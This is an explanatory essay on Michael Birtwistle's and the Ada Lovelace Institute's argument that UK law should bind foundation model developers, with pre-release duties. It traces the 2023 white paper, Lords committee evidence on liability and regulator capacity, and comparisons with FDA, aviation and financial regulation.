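# Michael Birtwistle's case for regulating the developers of foundation models

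## March 2023: the UK plan to regulate AI by its use

Michael Birtwistle works on law and policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body. He argues that governments cannot control the risks of the most general AI systems by regulating only the organisations that use them, because some of the risk arises earlier, in the companies that build them. He concludes that the law must bind those companies too, in part before they release anything. He made this case in 2023 and 2024 in response to a UK government plan that put no new legal duties on those companies.

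Birtwistle is Associate Director (Law and Policy) at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which says he explores the legal and regulatory tools needed to govern AI and data, mainly in the UK and the EU. Before that he led the regulatory work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, so he knew the government's thinking on AI from the inside before he began to criticise it. He advised there on official publications about AI governance and wrote the centre's AI Barometer. Earlier, he worked on charities and public services at NCVO, a membership body for voluntary organisations, and on civil justice at the Law Society.

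The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, created the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018. The institute's *Input to the Global Digital Compact* lists the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society and techUK, the technology industry's trade association, among the foundation's partners in creating it. The institute's mission, according to its *Strategy 2025-28* (2025), is to make data and AI "work for people and society". It does surveys, legal research and advocacy, and much of the research behind Birtwistle's case carries its name or a colleague's. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records him as a witness on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on the same panel as a representative of techUK.

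### What a foundation model is, and who stands behind it

A foundation model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and on which other companies can build products. Researchers at Stanford University popularised the term in 2021. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* (2023) quotes their definition, in which the developer trains the model on broad data and others can then adapt it to a wide range of tasks. A bank's model for predicting loan defaults is not a foundation model, because the bank could not also use it as a customer chatbot. "General-purpose AI" means nearly the same thing as "foundation model".

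Duolingo Max, a version of the language-learning app that role-plays conversations with the learner and explains the answers, runs on GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI. A product like this depends on a supply chain, the organisations that turn data and computing power into a model and then into something people use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) shows the layers of this chain in a diagram. At the top, somebody gathers the data, which for a language model means billions of words from the internet. Somebody also supplies the computing power for training, the long calculation in which the model picks up patterns from the data. The developer, here OpenAI, designs and trains the model.

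The next stage is hosting. The host either runs the model on its own servers and gives other companies access, or offers it as a download. OpenAI gives other companies access to GPT-4 through an application programming interface (API). Duolingo, for example, sends a request and gets text back without receiving a copy of the model. Duolingo builds its application on the model, and the end user is the person learning Spanish.

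One company may fill several of these six roles, for example by gathering the data, training the model, hosting it and selling an app. The chain can also extend beyond the user. When the institute redrew its diagram in July 2024, it added "affected persons", people an AI system affects even if they never use it, such as a loan applicant whose lender uses one.

Upstream means closer to the making of a model, and downstream means closer to its use. The organisation that puts an AI product to use, called the deployer, has often built on someone else's model. It can usually fine-tune that model, which means adjusting it with extra data, but it cannot fundamentally change the model through an API. A flaw introduced during training can therefore affect every product built on the model at once. The institute quotes European civil society groups, who wrote that a single model could underlie several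 hundred applications. The government accepted in its own plan that a defect in a foundation model could quickly affect all the products that companies had adapted from it.

### The white paper

That plan was the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, or statement of policy, that Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It rests on five principles:

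- AI systems should work reliably and safely, and should withstand attack
- people should be able to learn when an organisation is using AI and, as far as the setting requires, how the system reaches its decisions
- AI should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights
- somebody should be clearly answerable for a system at every stage of its life
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right, which the white paper calls "contestability and redress"

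Ministers gave the principles to the UK's existing regulators, each of which would interpret them for its own field. The Financial Conduct Authority would do so for banks and insurers, for instance, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for medical devices. The white paper gives the example of a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against groups that employers have tended to pass over. The equality regulator, the data protection regulator and the inspectorate for employment agencies would issue joint guidance on how to look for bias, what to tell people, how to let candidates object and what checks to make along the supply chain. If the firm had built on someone else's foundation model, the model's developer would be one of the suppliers to check.

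Regulators' remits overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, so the government also planned central support functions, though not a new AI regulator. Officials would monitor how the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy and watch for new developments. They would also support a "sandbox", a scheme in which regulators help firms bring new products to market, inform businesses and the public, and keep the UK's approach compatible with other countries' rules.

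The plan also would not involve a new statute, at least at first. Ministers expected to legislate later, "when parliamentary time allows", to require regulators to have due regard to the principles, but they would drop this duty if monitoring showed no need for it. The duty would have been light, because a regulator could comply by considering a principle and deciding that its sector needed no action. The government also said that its initial approach would create no new rights or routes to a remedy.

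The main reason for the plan was that the risk of an AI system depends on how it is used. A chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. Even "AI in critical infrastructure" is too broad to regulate as a single category, because it includes software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery. Regulators had also told ministers to consider what is lost by not using AI, which can be a lot in a hospital or a heavy industrial plant. On this view, people who know a sector are best placed to make these judgements, and a new regulator covering every sector would cause confusion and probably come into conflict with them.

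The other main reason was speed. Ministers thought that rigid legal definitions would date quickly, so they described AI by two traits instead. It is adaptive, meaning it learns patterns its programmers may not have foreseen, and it can act with some autonomy. Drawing on a review by Sir Patrick Vallance that had warned against rushed regulation, ministers feared that early legislation would burden businesses and slow innovation. They were particularly worried about small firms, since most digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people and cannot easily pay for lawyers. Having left the EU, the UK was also free to depart from the EU's proposed AI Act, which graded AI products by how harmful they might be.

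The case for regulating AI by its use is persuasive for ordinary products. A medical regulator will judge a diagnostic tool better than a general AI office could, and putting a clothing retailer's chatbot through the same checks would achieve little. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, independent scholars Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) also judged that a sector-led approach could support governance suited to its context. Their reservations were about what central government was increasingly emphasising.

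Foundation models fit the argument less well, because they don't yet have a single context of use when the developer trains them. The UK Government acknowledged that large language models were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator". It also set out a sensible general rule that legal responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to identify, assess and mitigate a risk. For a fault that arises in training, that would often seem to be the developer. But ministers worried that making developers answer for everything third parties might do with a model would hamper innovation, and that businesses might not adopt AI if they were made liable instead. They concluded that it was too soon to decide about liability and "premature" to take specific action on foundation models.

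The government still left open two ways to regulate developers. Regulators could issue guidance or requirements for developers of language models under their existing powers. The government also suggested a new legal duty to report models above a certain size, probably measured by the computing power used to train them. It consulted on using computing power as a tool of governance but made no commitments.

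The government did fund expertise. The white paper mentions a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose job was to build UK capability in the technology, and the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gives the initial commitment, made in April 2023, as £100 million. The Taskforce's purpose soon changed. In *What's the rush*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells quotes the first announcement, which was largely about "sovereign" national capabilities for the benefit of public services, with safety further down. By the time Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair, the mandate was to lead research into AI safety. The Taskforce was a forerunner of the AI Safety Institute and had no power to make developers do anything.

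### Whom a rule binds, and when

Rules on AI differ in whom they bind and, separately, in when they apply. Use-based regulation, the white paper's method, binds organisations where they use AI, usually through the regulator of their sector. A rule on developers binds the company that designs and trains the model, whatever its customers do with it. Either kind can be ex ante or ex post. A company must satisfy an ex ante rule in advance, and if it must do so before it may sell or release a product, the rule is a pre-market requirement. Ex post measures, such as fines, compensation or an order to stop, come after something has gone wrong.

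In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the institute, Brown (2023) gives an example from mortgage lending. The financial and equality regulators could require fairness testing of the systems that assess applicants, and could take enforcement action later if a system still proved biased. A use-based regime can therefore act in advance, but in this case the duty falls on the bank. To meet it, the bank may need the cooperation of its suppliers, possibly all the way up to the developer of the underlying model. Brown warns that some companies, perhaps small UK businesses, will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk themselves. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe a related obstacle, an "accountability horizon" beyond which an organisation can see little of the others in the chain.

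A pre-market requirement on the developer would work more directly. OpenAI, for example, would have to show a regulator the results of certain tests before it released a model. The bank, the language app and everyone else who built on the model would then start from one that had passed those tests.

Existing law could already reach developers in 2023. Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, from processing Italian users' personal data until the company added several protections, including better safeguards for children. UK data protection law derives from the same EU regulation that the Italian authority enforced. But the authority acted after the product was already in public use, and it could do so only because personal data was involved. A model can give dangerous advice or help somebody write malicious software without breaking data protection law. The UK plan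 included no duty designed for foundation model developers that would apply before release.

### Birtwistle's response in spring 2023

Birtwistle's first objections to the plan were about legal force and money. In *UK rules out new AI regulator*, a BBC News report on the white paper's publication, he welcomed the idea of regulation but warned of "significant gaps" that could leave harms unaddressed. He said the plan put "no new legal obligations" on anyone, whether they regulated, developed or used AI, and that regulators could expect at most a slight duty later. He also thought the UK would struggle to regulate AI across so many sectors without substantial investment in its existing regulators.

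The white paper partly supports both of his points. Some regulators had told the government that they lacked the statutory basis to apply the principles, and government research had found potential gaps in AI expertise at many regulators. Simon Elliott, a lawyer at Dentons, told the BBC that the approach was "light-touch" and made the UK an outlier. Birtwistle also called it "light-touch" in a February 2024 statement from the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), which credited ministers with having strengthened their plans since the white paper.

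In the remarks the BBC printed, Birtwistle mentions developers as one item in a list and asks for nothing that would apply to them alone. His New Statesman article, *The government must move more quickly on AI regulation*, probably from April 2023, comes a little closer to a case for regulating them. It ran under the question of why anyone should expect less for AI than for new cars, which nobody would design without road safety laws. The comparison is apt because road safety law covers the vehicle as well as the driver. On 13 June he and Matt Davies published three tests for the government's plans, which the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2023) cited in a submission that month. The institute's full report followed in July, and one of its 18 recommendations was to explore regulatory powers aimed at developers, for use before harm occurs.

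## July to October 2023: why rules on use do not reach the developer

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its full report on 18 July 2023. Matt Davies wrote it, and the institute credits Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve with "substantive contributions", so the argument is only partly Birtwistle's. On 17 October he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models, and that evidence is a better record of his own views.

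Birtwistle began by conceding to the peers that there are "a lot of advantages" to regulating AI as close as possible to the point of use, because its effects depend so much on context. But he thought this would work only if regulators had enough money and power, covered every area where AI was likely to matter, and coordinated with each other. The institute's research suggested that the UK did not yet meet those conditions.

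More money and better coordination could in principle fix that. He also argued that many of a foundation model's risks come from its developer's decisions, while the white paper was mainly about the organisations that use AI. Money and coordination would do much less about this problem.

### How a flaw spreads

Suppose a developer trains a language model that rates the same CV lower when the name sounds foreign. An employer uses the model to sift job applications, a letting agent uses it to screen tenants, and a council uses it to sort requests for help. All three inherit the bias. Each sees only its own results, which may be too few to reveal a pattern, and none of them can inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the employer notices the problem and works around it, the letting agent and the council are still using a biased model.

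The example is invented, but many deployers could be exposed to the same problem. Birtwistle thought that a core part of the digital economy might come to depend on foundation models, probably from a fairly small number of companies based outside the UK. Deployers may need their suppliers' help to meet their own legal duties, so Brown recommended that regulators require companies to share information along the supply chain. Deployers also need a way to report faults to the supplier who can fix them.

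Microsoft argued that developers can't see very far down the chain either. In evidence quoted in the inquiry's report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the company wrote that developers would "not be in a position to mitigate" the risks of many different uses that they could barely see. Birtwistle partly agreed, telling the peers that when customers fine-tune or retrain a model, its developer finds it harder to see what might go wrong further down the chain.

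Microsoft is right about risks that depend on how a model is used. OpenAI, for example, can't know how an employer will weigh a model's score against an interview. But nobody downstream can remove a fault that arises in training, so the argument supports dividing the duties between developers and deployers. That will sometimes be difficult, and the institute acknowledged that regulators may struggle to tell which of the two is better placed to remedy a given harm.

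### The medicines regulator's reach

Birtwistle's best example is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). He said it works from safety cases, which are a company's documented arguments that its product is safe enough for a stated purpose. This lets the MHRA look all the way up the supply chain, which he said most regulators cannot do.

A company might build software to help doctors decide which patients to see first, using a foundation model that gives less weight to women's descriptions of pain than to men's. The MHRA could require the model's developer to prevent this discrimination in medical devices, but not in other uses. The developer could therefore comply by supplying a corrected version to makers of medical devices and leaving everyone else with the original. An insurer assessing injury claims would still be using a flawed model, as would a benefits office.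 Birtwistle told the Communications and Digital Committee that the MHRA "will not be able to effect those changes across all other users".

A developer might correct the model for everybody, if only to avoid maintaining two versions. One regulator's demand would then help every user. But the other users would be relying on the developer finding this convenient, and they might never learn that there had been a problem.

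Even within a hospital, several regulators share oversight. Brown describes a tool that checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer. It includes a voice recognition model, bought from another company, that transcribes doctors' comments. The MHRA assesses the tool's safety. The data protection and equality regulators can ask for documents about the models inside it, and so can the Care Quality Commission when it inspects the care.

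### Uneven powers and missing regulators

The UK has more than 90 regulators. Birtwistle thought that five or six of them, mostly the digital ones, were well placed to demand information about AI, with dozens of others in a "very long tail". He described Ofcom, the communications regulator, as at least half a dozen regulators in one body, with different powers in each field. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told the same session that only some regulators can write their own rules, and that some have to go to court to enforce anything. The Ada Lovelace Institute gave the example of education regulators, which cannot compel organisations to publish data.

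Staffing was just as uneven. When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote to ten regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority reported more than 75 data scientists, and Ofcom reported 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with much of the bias caused by AI, had no data scientists and no specialists in AI governance. The MHRA, which had the legal reach in Birtwistle's example, had only two data scientists and the equivalent of one and a half governance specialists.

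Some fields have no regulator. Birtwistle mentioned recruitment and employment, and central government's administration of tax and benefits. The July report added retail, and described the oversight of schools and policing as uneven.

The institute paid the law firm AWO to assess how well people would be protected in three hypothetical cases. In one, a mortgage lender uses AI to analyse applicants' biometric data. AWO rated the chance that a regulator would prevent the harm as "medium", because the Financial Conduct Authority concentrates on one sector and has strong enforcement powers, and a wronged applicant could take the case to a free ombudsman. In another, the Department for Work and Pensions advises benefits claimants through a chatbot built on a foundation model. AWO thought a regulator was "very unlikely" to prevent the harm, since the only one available was the Information Commissioner's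 Office, the data protection regulator, which takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. AWO's assessment of the third case, software that manages shifts at work, was closer to that of the chatbot than that of the mortgage lender. These are lawyers' judgments about hypothetical cases, commissioned by the institute, but they suggest that protection depends heavily on where an organisation uses AI.

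Birtwistle also argued that a technology becomes much harder to regulate after it has spread widely, because people and businesses come to depend on it. Within a year, language models had gone from demonstrations to features of search engines and office software. He warned that even if ministers published a bill the next day, it would probably take months or years to come into force, and companies would keep building on the models in the meantime. A regulator that finds a serious fault once many products depend on a model must either tolerate the fault or break those products.

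### Who pays when the model is at fault

The same gap affects liability, meaning who has to pay when an AI system does harm. Suppose a small British firm builds a chatbot on a large American developer's model and sells it to letting agents. The developer's standard terms limit what it will pay if the model goes wrong, and the firm is too small to negotiate. A tenant loses money because the chatbot gives them false information about an eviction. The letting agent and the firm may have to pay for a flaw in the model that neither could have found, and may recover little or nothing from the developer.

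In theory the parties could prevent this by writing contracts that put each risk on whoever can best control it. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that they would, because market dynamics may push legal and financial risk towards the smaller organisations at the end of the chain. It thought this would be particularly bad for the UK, whose AI strengths tend to be in products and services more than in building the underlying models.

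Large deployers were worried too. Zoë Webster, then director of data and AI solutions at BT, told the Lords inquiry that her company could have to answer for problems in a model "where we have no idea what data it was trained on", and that this was limiting adoption. Professor John McDermid, a specialist in safety-critical software, said that in aviation the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless the customer has made a mistake, such as in maintenance. He didn't think language models were directly comparable, but considered them "far too complex to transfer liability to the user".

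The UK government later conceded much of this in its *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024). Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation* quotes an official review's early findings that businesses may be "on the hook" for risks they cannot fully understand or mitigate. The government also accepted that existing laws and powers can make it hard to hold developers to account.

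The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's more recent final statement on AI harms supports this view. The taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), it expects existing contract and tort law to govern most cases. Where no contract settles the matter, a claimant will usually have to prove negligence. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that foundation model developers will generally be less exposed to liability when the harm comes from an unforeseeable or poorly tested use.

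According to the law firm A&O Shearman, a foundation model has so many uses that it may be difficult to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular one. This makes the developer harder to sue, even though the same range of uses lets a flaw spread widely. The firm calls the application developers and deployers left with the risk the "squeezed middle".

### What the July report asked for

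Five of the Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendations directly concern developers. Recommendation 7, on powers over developers, also asked the government to explore a common set of powers for regulators. These would let regulators demand information from any company that develops, deploys or uses AI, and make companies that build or sell AI tools meet safety requirements. The institute accepted that regulators could already impose such requirements in theory, but doubted that they could in practice, because many look at a technology only when somebody sells or uses it.

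Recommendation 16 would require developers operating in the UK to report to the government. They might have to give notice when they begin a large training run, provide access to training data, and share the results of their internal audits and details of their supply chains. The institute wanted this to cover every powerful foundation model available in the UK, not only the most advanced "frontier" models, because that category is hard to define and its definition keeps changing. Reporting could begin under voluntary agreements or contracts and become a legal duty later.

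In recommendation 8, the institute asked for legislation to clarify the law on liability and perhaps to redistribute the risk. In recommendation 9, it asked for much more money for regulators, comparable to the funding for regulating civil nuclear power, aviation, medicines, road and rail, which runs to tens of millions of pounds or more a year. Birtwistle gave the peers the same figure, and Katherine Holden of techUK agreed that it was about right. In recommendation 13, the institute asked ministers to set aside parliamentary time straight away, because new powers, liability rules and compulsory reporting would probably all need primary legislation.

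These proposals do not specify which tests a developer's model should pass, or what result would be good enough. Birtwistle also told the Communications and Digital Committee that the institute had "not taken a position" on whether regulation should be the job of a new body, the government's central functions or existing regulators. He wanted the "regulatory capability" to look at developers, and potentially at the companies that host their models. It is reasonable to establish the need for regulation before choosing who should do it, but the choice affects the cost, the speed and the risk of conflict with existing regulators. That risk had been one of the government's reasons for rejecting a new regulator.

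### The other witnesses

Holden, who led techUK's work on AI, supported the white paper. She said many regulators already had sufficient powers to oversee language models, although whether they had the capacity was a separate question. Her example was the Information Commissioner's Office, which had just issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its AI chatbot. She wanted a thorough central review of what was new about the risks, and of how existing regulation dealt with them, before anyone gave regulators more powers in a "knee-jerk response". She accepted that regulators might turn out to need them.

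Birtwistle replied that what she said was true of perhaps five or six regulators. The Snap case shows only that a well-equipped regulator can act against a deployer, because it concerned data protection and the company that offered the chatbot. But Holden's request for a review was fair. The July report mentioned research still under way at the Alan Turing Institute to map regulators' powers and find the gaps, so in 2023 nobody had a complete account of what regulators could already do.

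Ostmann also broadly supported the white paper, but he saw potential gaps in regulators' ability to reach developers. He explained that a regulator like the Financial Conduct Authority has a "perimeter", with some companies inside it and others outside. A bank that uses ChatGPT to answer customers is inside the perimeter, but OpenAI ordinarily is not. The bank remains responsible for the chatbot, but may be unable to check it properly if the developer will not explain how it built the system or used the data. Regulators that work across sectors can sometimes reach the developer, but only on their own subject, such as competition or data protection. Ostmann thought there might be value in "at the very least" transparency or reporting requirements.

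His colleagues went a little further in written evidence to the inquiry, in which the Alan Turing Institute called sector-specific regulation "necessary but not sufficient" for trustworthy AI. It suggested that developers could be responsible for proving that their systems had certain properties, provided an outside body had the expertise and power to check. It also raised the possibility of licensing developers, but considered a register more feasible in the near term.

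All three witnesses wanted existing regulators to handle particular uses of AI and said those regulators needed more money. They disagreed mainly about whether the gap in regulation of developers was already clear enough to justify new powers.

### What the Lords committee accepted

In its report of 2 February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee supported the white paper's overall approach and declined to recommend "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at" large language models. It concluded that the technology was too new and the uncertainties too high, and that such a law might accidentally stifle innovation.

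The committee was much less happy with how ministers were carrying out their plan. It thought the white paper's success depended on the central functions, but these had 23 staff, and at the end of November 2023 regulators still did not know how the functions would operate. The committee asked for standard powers for the main regulators to gather information and audit AI systems, and for penalties large enough to deter serious wrongdoing. This is close to part of the institute's recommendation 7.

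On developers, the committee cited Birtwistle's point that regulators had limited capacity to deal with problems at their source. But the Information Commissioner's Office told the committee it believed it could act across the "entirety of the value chain". The equality regulator thought the same of itself, although the committee suspected that in practice it might have to seek information about a model through an intermediary. The committee concluded that developers bear some responsibility for their products, but that the extent of their liability was unclear. It asked the government to refer the question to the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law in England and Wales.

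The committee's boldest recommendation was mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with the results shared with the government. It also called for powers to enforce safety recommendations and to suspend a model's release or recall it if it posed a credible threat to public safety. The July report had not spelled out a power to stop a release. But the institute wanted reporting on all powerful foundation models, whereas a model that was merely biased, like the one that marks down foreign-sounding names, might never count as high-risk enough for the committee's tests.

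Ministers would seem to need some new statute to suspend a release, so the committee was probably objecting to a large law written only for language models, not to all legislation. It asked the AI Safety Institute to develop the tests with industry, regulators and civil society. It did not say which body should have the power to stop a release, a question Birtwistle had also left open in October.

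## October 2023 to October 2024: lessons from medicines, aviation and finance

Birtwistle also offered the peers on the Communications and Digital Committee the regulation of planes and medicines as a model to copy. He said people trust these products because well-funded regulators can demand proof that they are safe. The comparison fits his argument about developers, since nobody expects an airline or a pharmacist to check the manufacturer's work alone.

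The same month, just before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety, his Ada Lovelace Institute published *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing on how Britain regulates such industries. According to the briefing, regulators in aviation, medicines, food, energy and finance have statutory powers, and none of these sectors relies on companies to police themselves. The regulators are also well funded. The Civil Aviation Authority had about £140 million a year and 1,270 staff, the MHRA about £120 million and 1,177, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation about £90 million and 671. By contrast, the government's AI taskforce had a single sum of £100 million to last 18 months.

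In 1937 a poisonous medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people in the United States. The next year, according to the AI Now Institute, an American research group, Congress barred companies from marketing a drug until they had applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with proof of its safety. Birtwistle was asking Parliament to act before any disaster on that scale, so a regulator of foundation models would start with much less evidence of what can go wrong than Congress had.

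### Taking a language model through the FDA's process

The Ada Lovelace Institute's most detailed work on the comparison is *Safe before sale* (2023), which Birtwistle had told the peers to expect. Merlin Stein, a doctoral student at Oxford, and Connor Dunlop, who led the institute's work on EU policy, wrote it and do not list Birtwistle as a contributor. Calls for an "FDA for AI" were already common. The AI expert Gary Marcus had asked the US Senate in May 2023 for safety reviews like the FDA's, and 43 submissions to a US government inquiry mentioned the agency. But as far as Stein and Dunlop could tell, nobody had worked out in detail what FDA-style regulation would mean for a general-purpose model. They interviewed 20 people, nine from civil society and three from leading AI companies, and acknowledged that many of the 20 might strongly favour the FDA's approach.

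Stein and Dunlop give a simplified account of the FDA's process using an imaginary device, software that finds a suitable vein and guides a robotic arm to take blood. Suppose a developer wants to put a language model through the same steps before selling API access to it. The model has the same bias against foreign-sounding names as the one in the earlier hiring example, and the developer hasn't noticed.

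The FDA puts medical devices into three classes according to how much harm they could do, and the class determines how much evidence the maker must provide. The blood-taking software goes into Class III, the most dangerous class, which contains only about 2 per cent of medical software. This system works because a medical device has a stated purpose. But the language model that sifts CVs can also help with homework, legal letters and computer code. Stein and Dunlop thought foundation models were at least as complex as Class III devices and potentially as dangerous, but they left open whether every model should face the same checks. Regulators might sort models by how general they are and how the developer distributes them, and later by how many people and products use them. Sorting them this way would indicate how far a flaw could spread, though not which flaws to look for.

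Before a trial begins, the maker must agree with the FDA what it has to show, and the FDA must approve its design. In the example, the maker tests its software on 50 patients at each of 15 sites, aiming for 98 per cent accuracy and shorter waiting times. It submits the results with an account of the device's intended uses, limitations, benefits and risks. This file serves as a safety case, and the maker can't sell the device without it.

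The language model's developer could do some of this quite easily. It could submit thousands of identical CVs under different names and compare the scores, which would probably expose the bias. But somebody has to think of that test, and of tests for all the other uses. Average results can also hide bias. The FDA considers whether a product does what its maker claims, so software that is accurate across a whole population may pass its review even if it is inaccurate for a minority. Stein and Dunlop mention healthcare algorithms that misjudged Black patients' needs because they relied on past spending.

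Stein and Dunlop thought approval should come once a risk is identifiable but before it can spread. For a foundation model, they chose the point just before general release. A correction then reaches every user, which the MHRA could not achieve in Birtwistle's example. Some risks will still be hard to see, such as those of a hiring tool that nobody has yet built on the model. Stein and Dunlop therefore wanted sector regulators to approve high-risk uses separately. The FDA similarly requires further approval before ready-made software is used in a critical setting, unless it has already approved the software for that setting. But recruitment has no regulator of its own in the UK, as Birtwistle had pointed out, so nobody would check the hiring tool.

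Software also changes after approval. The FDA lets makers agree some later changes with it in advance, and a new device that resembles an approved one can take a shorter route to market. Reviews of this route found that successive devices had drifted away from the use the FDA originally approved. Language models seem especially prone to this drift, since developers update them often and each version resembles the last. Aviation has had the same trouble, with companies underreporting changes to avoid costs such as retraining. Stein and Dunlop cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flawed flight control system led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

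The FDA's access to information would transfer best to foundation models. The agency can inspect a company's records and premises, and in some cases its internal emails, though it publishes only a summary of what it learns about safety and efficacy. Even without a complete list of possible harms, a regulator with similar powers could check whether the language model's developer had ever tested for bias in hiring.

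Monitoring after sale would be harder. The FDA reviews safety data every six to 12 months and keeps a database of adverse events. Stein and Dunlop credit a similar practice in aviation, the recording of incidents, with helping to cut the risk of death by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. But harm from a language model can be less obvious than a crash or a botched blood test. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that a model was involved.

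As a last resort, the FDA can issue a recall when a safety problem emerges. The developer of a foundation model could replace a model behind an API for all its customers at once, although this might break some of their products. It could not take back copies that people had already downloaded. Stein and Dunlop list the feasibility of recalls among their open questions.

### Approval before release

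Stein and Dunlop make 16 recommendations. The most important is a "pre-market approval gate" for foundation models. A developer would have to give the regulator evidence that its model was safe and ready for the market. The evidence would come from the developer's own tests, outside auditors and possibly a sandbox, and the regulator could refuse approval. The proposal goes well beyond the July report, which only asked ministers to explore such powers.

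Other duties would apply before and after approval. Developers would notify the regulator of large training runs, document their models and data, and report serious incidents, including near misses. Companies that supply computing power would register their chips and check who was using them for large training runs. Developers and deployers would have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful. Regulators could inspect premises, and the law would protect whistleblowers. The recommendations on liability and regulators' funding largely repeat the July report.

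This licence would cover the model rather than the developer. A bank needs permission to operate, whereas an AI company could train a model after notifying the regulator and would need approval only to release it. The difference would matter little to a start-up with a single model, because a refusal would leave it with nothing to sell.

In the early years, regulators would probably refuse approval more because of missing evidence than because of a failed test. The industry had no agreed standard for a safe foundation model, so Stein and Dunlop proposed that approval should depend at first on transparency and exploratory testing. Regulators would set fixed thresholds once they had learned enough. Stein and Dunlop did not settle which models would need approval or whether AI should have its own version of the FDA. They suggested considering a separate regulator for foundation models, which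 went further than Birtwistle had in October.

### Can anyone list the harms in advance?

The AI Now Institute had meanwhile gathered lawyers, doctors, computer scientists and former officials to examine the same idea. In a memo published in early 2024, it concluded that the FDA's methods translate most directly to applications, where somebody can check whether a product works for its purpose. For a base model, meaning a foundation model before anyone builds on it, identifying every possible harm in advance might be "intractable".

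The criticism comes from people who broadly want stronger regulation. Sarah Myers West of AI Now took part in the discussion, and Stein and Dunlop had interviewed her for their paper. The group did not agree on everything, but the memo describes approval before sale as potentially the most powerful point to intervene, because companies have most reason to comply then. It also credits the FDA with making drug companies produce knowledge they would otherwise have had little reason to gather.

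AI Now is right that no regulator could draw up a complete list of harms, but drug trials miss some risks too. A regulator could still list many harms, starting with the kinds of discrimination the law already forbids, and a test for those would catch the biased CV scores. The bigger problem is that people take a medicine's approval as assurance that it is safe for its stated use, and no regulator could give that assurance about a model with thousands of uses.

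Benefits are even harder to assess. The FDA approves some drugs with severe risks because they do enough good, so it has to measure efficacy as well as harm. For a cancer drug, it might measure how many patients survive. Nobody has an equivalent measure for a general language model, and the AI Now Institute argued that developers should have to explain what benefits their systems offer. Without such evidence, a regulator would have to guess whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

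### What finance adds

The AI Now Institute suggested that financial regulation, which addresses systemic risk, might be a more useful parallel for base models. Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, examined finance, medicines and carbon emissions for the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Bank of England runs annual stress tests to assess whether the largest financial institutions would withstand several severe but realistic events happening together. If they look too weak, regulators may require them to hold more capital.

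Davies and Smakman thought AI might need comparable methods. A regulator could ask, for instance, what would happen to banks, hospitals and benefits offices if a model they all relied on stopped working for a week. It would not need to predict the cause of the failure, which answers part of AI Now's objection. But a stress test would not help the job applicant with the foreign-sounding name, so it could supplement model approval but not replace it.

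Anyone who prefers finance as the parallel is closer to licensing developers than Stein and Dunlop were. A financial company must show the regulator how it will govern itself, what it intends to do and how it will comply with the rules. Its senior staff must pass a "fit and proper" test, and regulators can later fine or suspend them personally. Davies and Smakman thought that similar rules on conduct might give AI developers more reason to put consumers first.

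Davies and Smakman concluded that regulators or other independent bodies should decide what companies have to measure before a product enters the market. Drug companies help to design the measures for their trials, but the regulator has the final say. They also warned against relying on the initial approval. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of adverse drug reactions in the UK go unreported. A study of cancer medicines approved in the EU found that companies had missed the deadline for 47 per cent of the follow-up work that regulators required.

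A British regulator would have limited influence over American developers. Davies and Smakman found that smaller countries tend to follow decisions on medicines made by the FDA and its EU counterpart, whose markets together account for well over half of global sales of new medicines. They concluded that the UK would gain little from weaker AI rules than those in the United States and the EU. The UK also has limited room for stricter rules, because a developer might release its model elsewhere first if approval cost much more in Britain.

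### Independence and who pays for it

In all three sectors, statute gives regulators operational independence. Ministers appoint their leaders, but Parliament scrutinises their work. Davies and Smakman found no independent public institution in the UK with AI governance at the centre of its remit.

They were also sceptical of giving safety regulators a second duty to promote innovation or growth, as Parliament has done with the MHRA and the main financial regulators. They cited evidence that about two-thirds of drugs given accelerated approval are no better than the alternatives, and that these drugs have more safety problems and withdrawals. This is stronger evidence against hurried approval than against growth duties. However, some experts they interviewed believed that the MHRA's growth objective had shifted its attention from patients towards industry.

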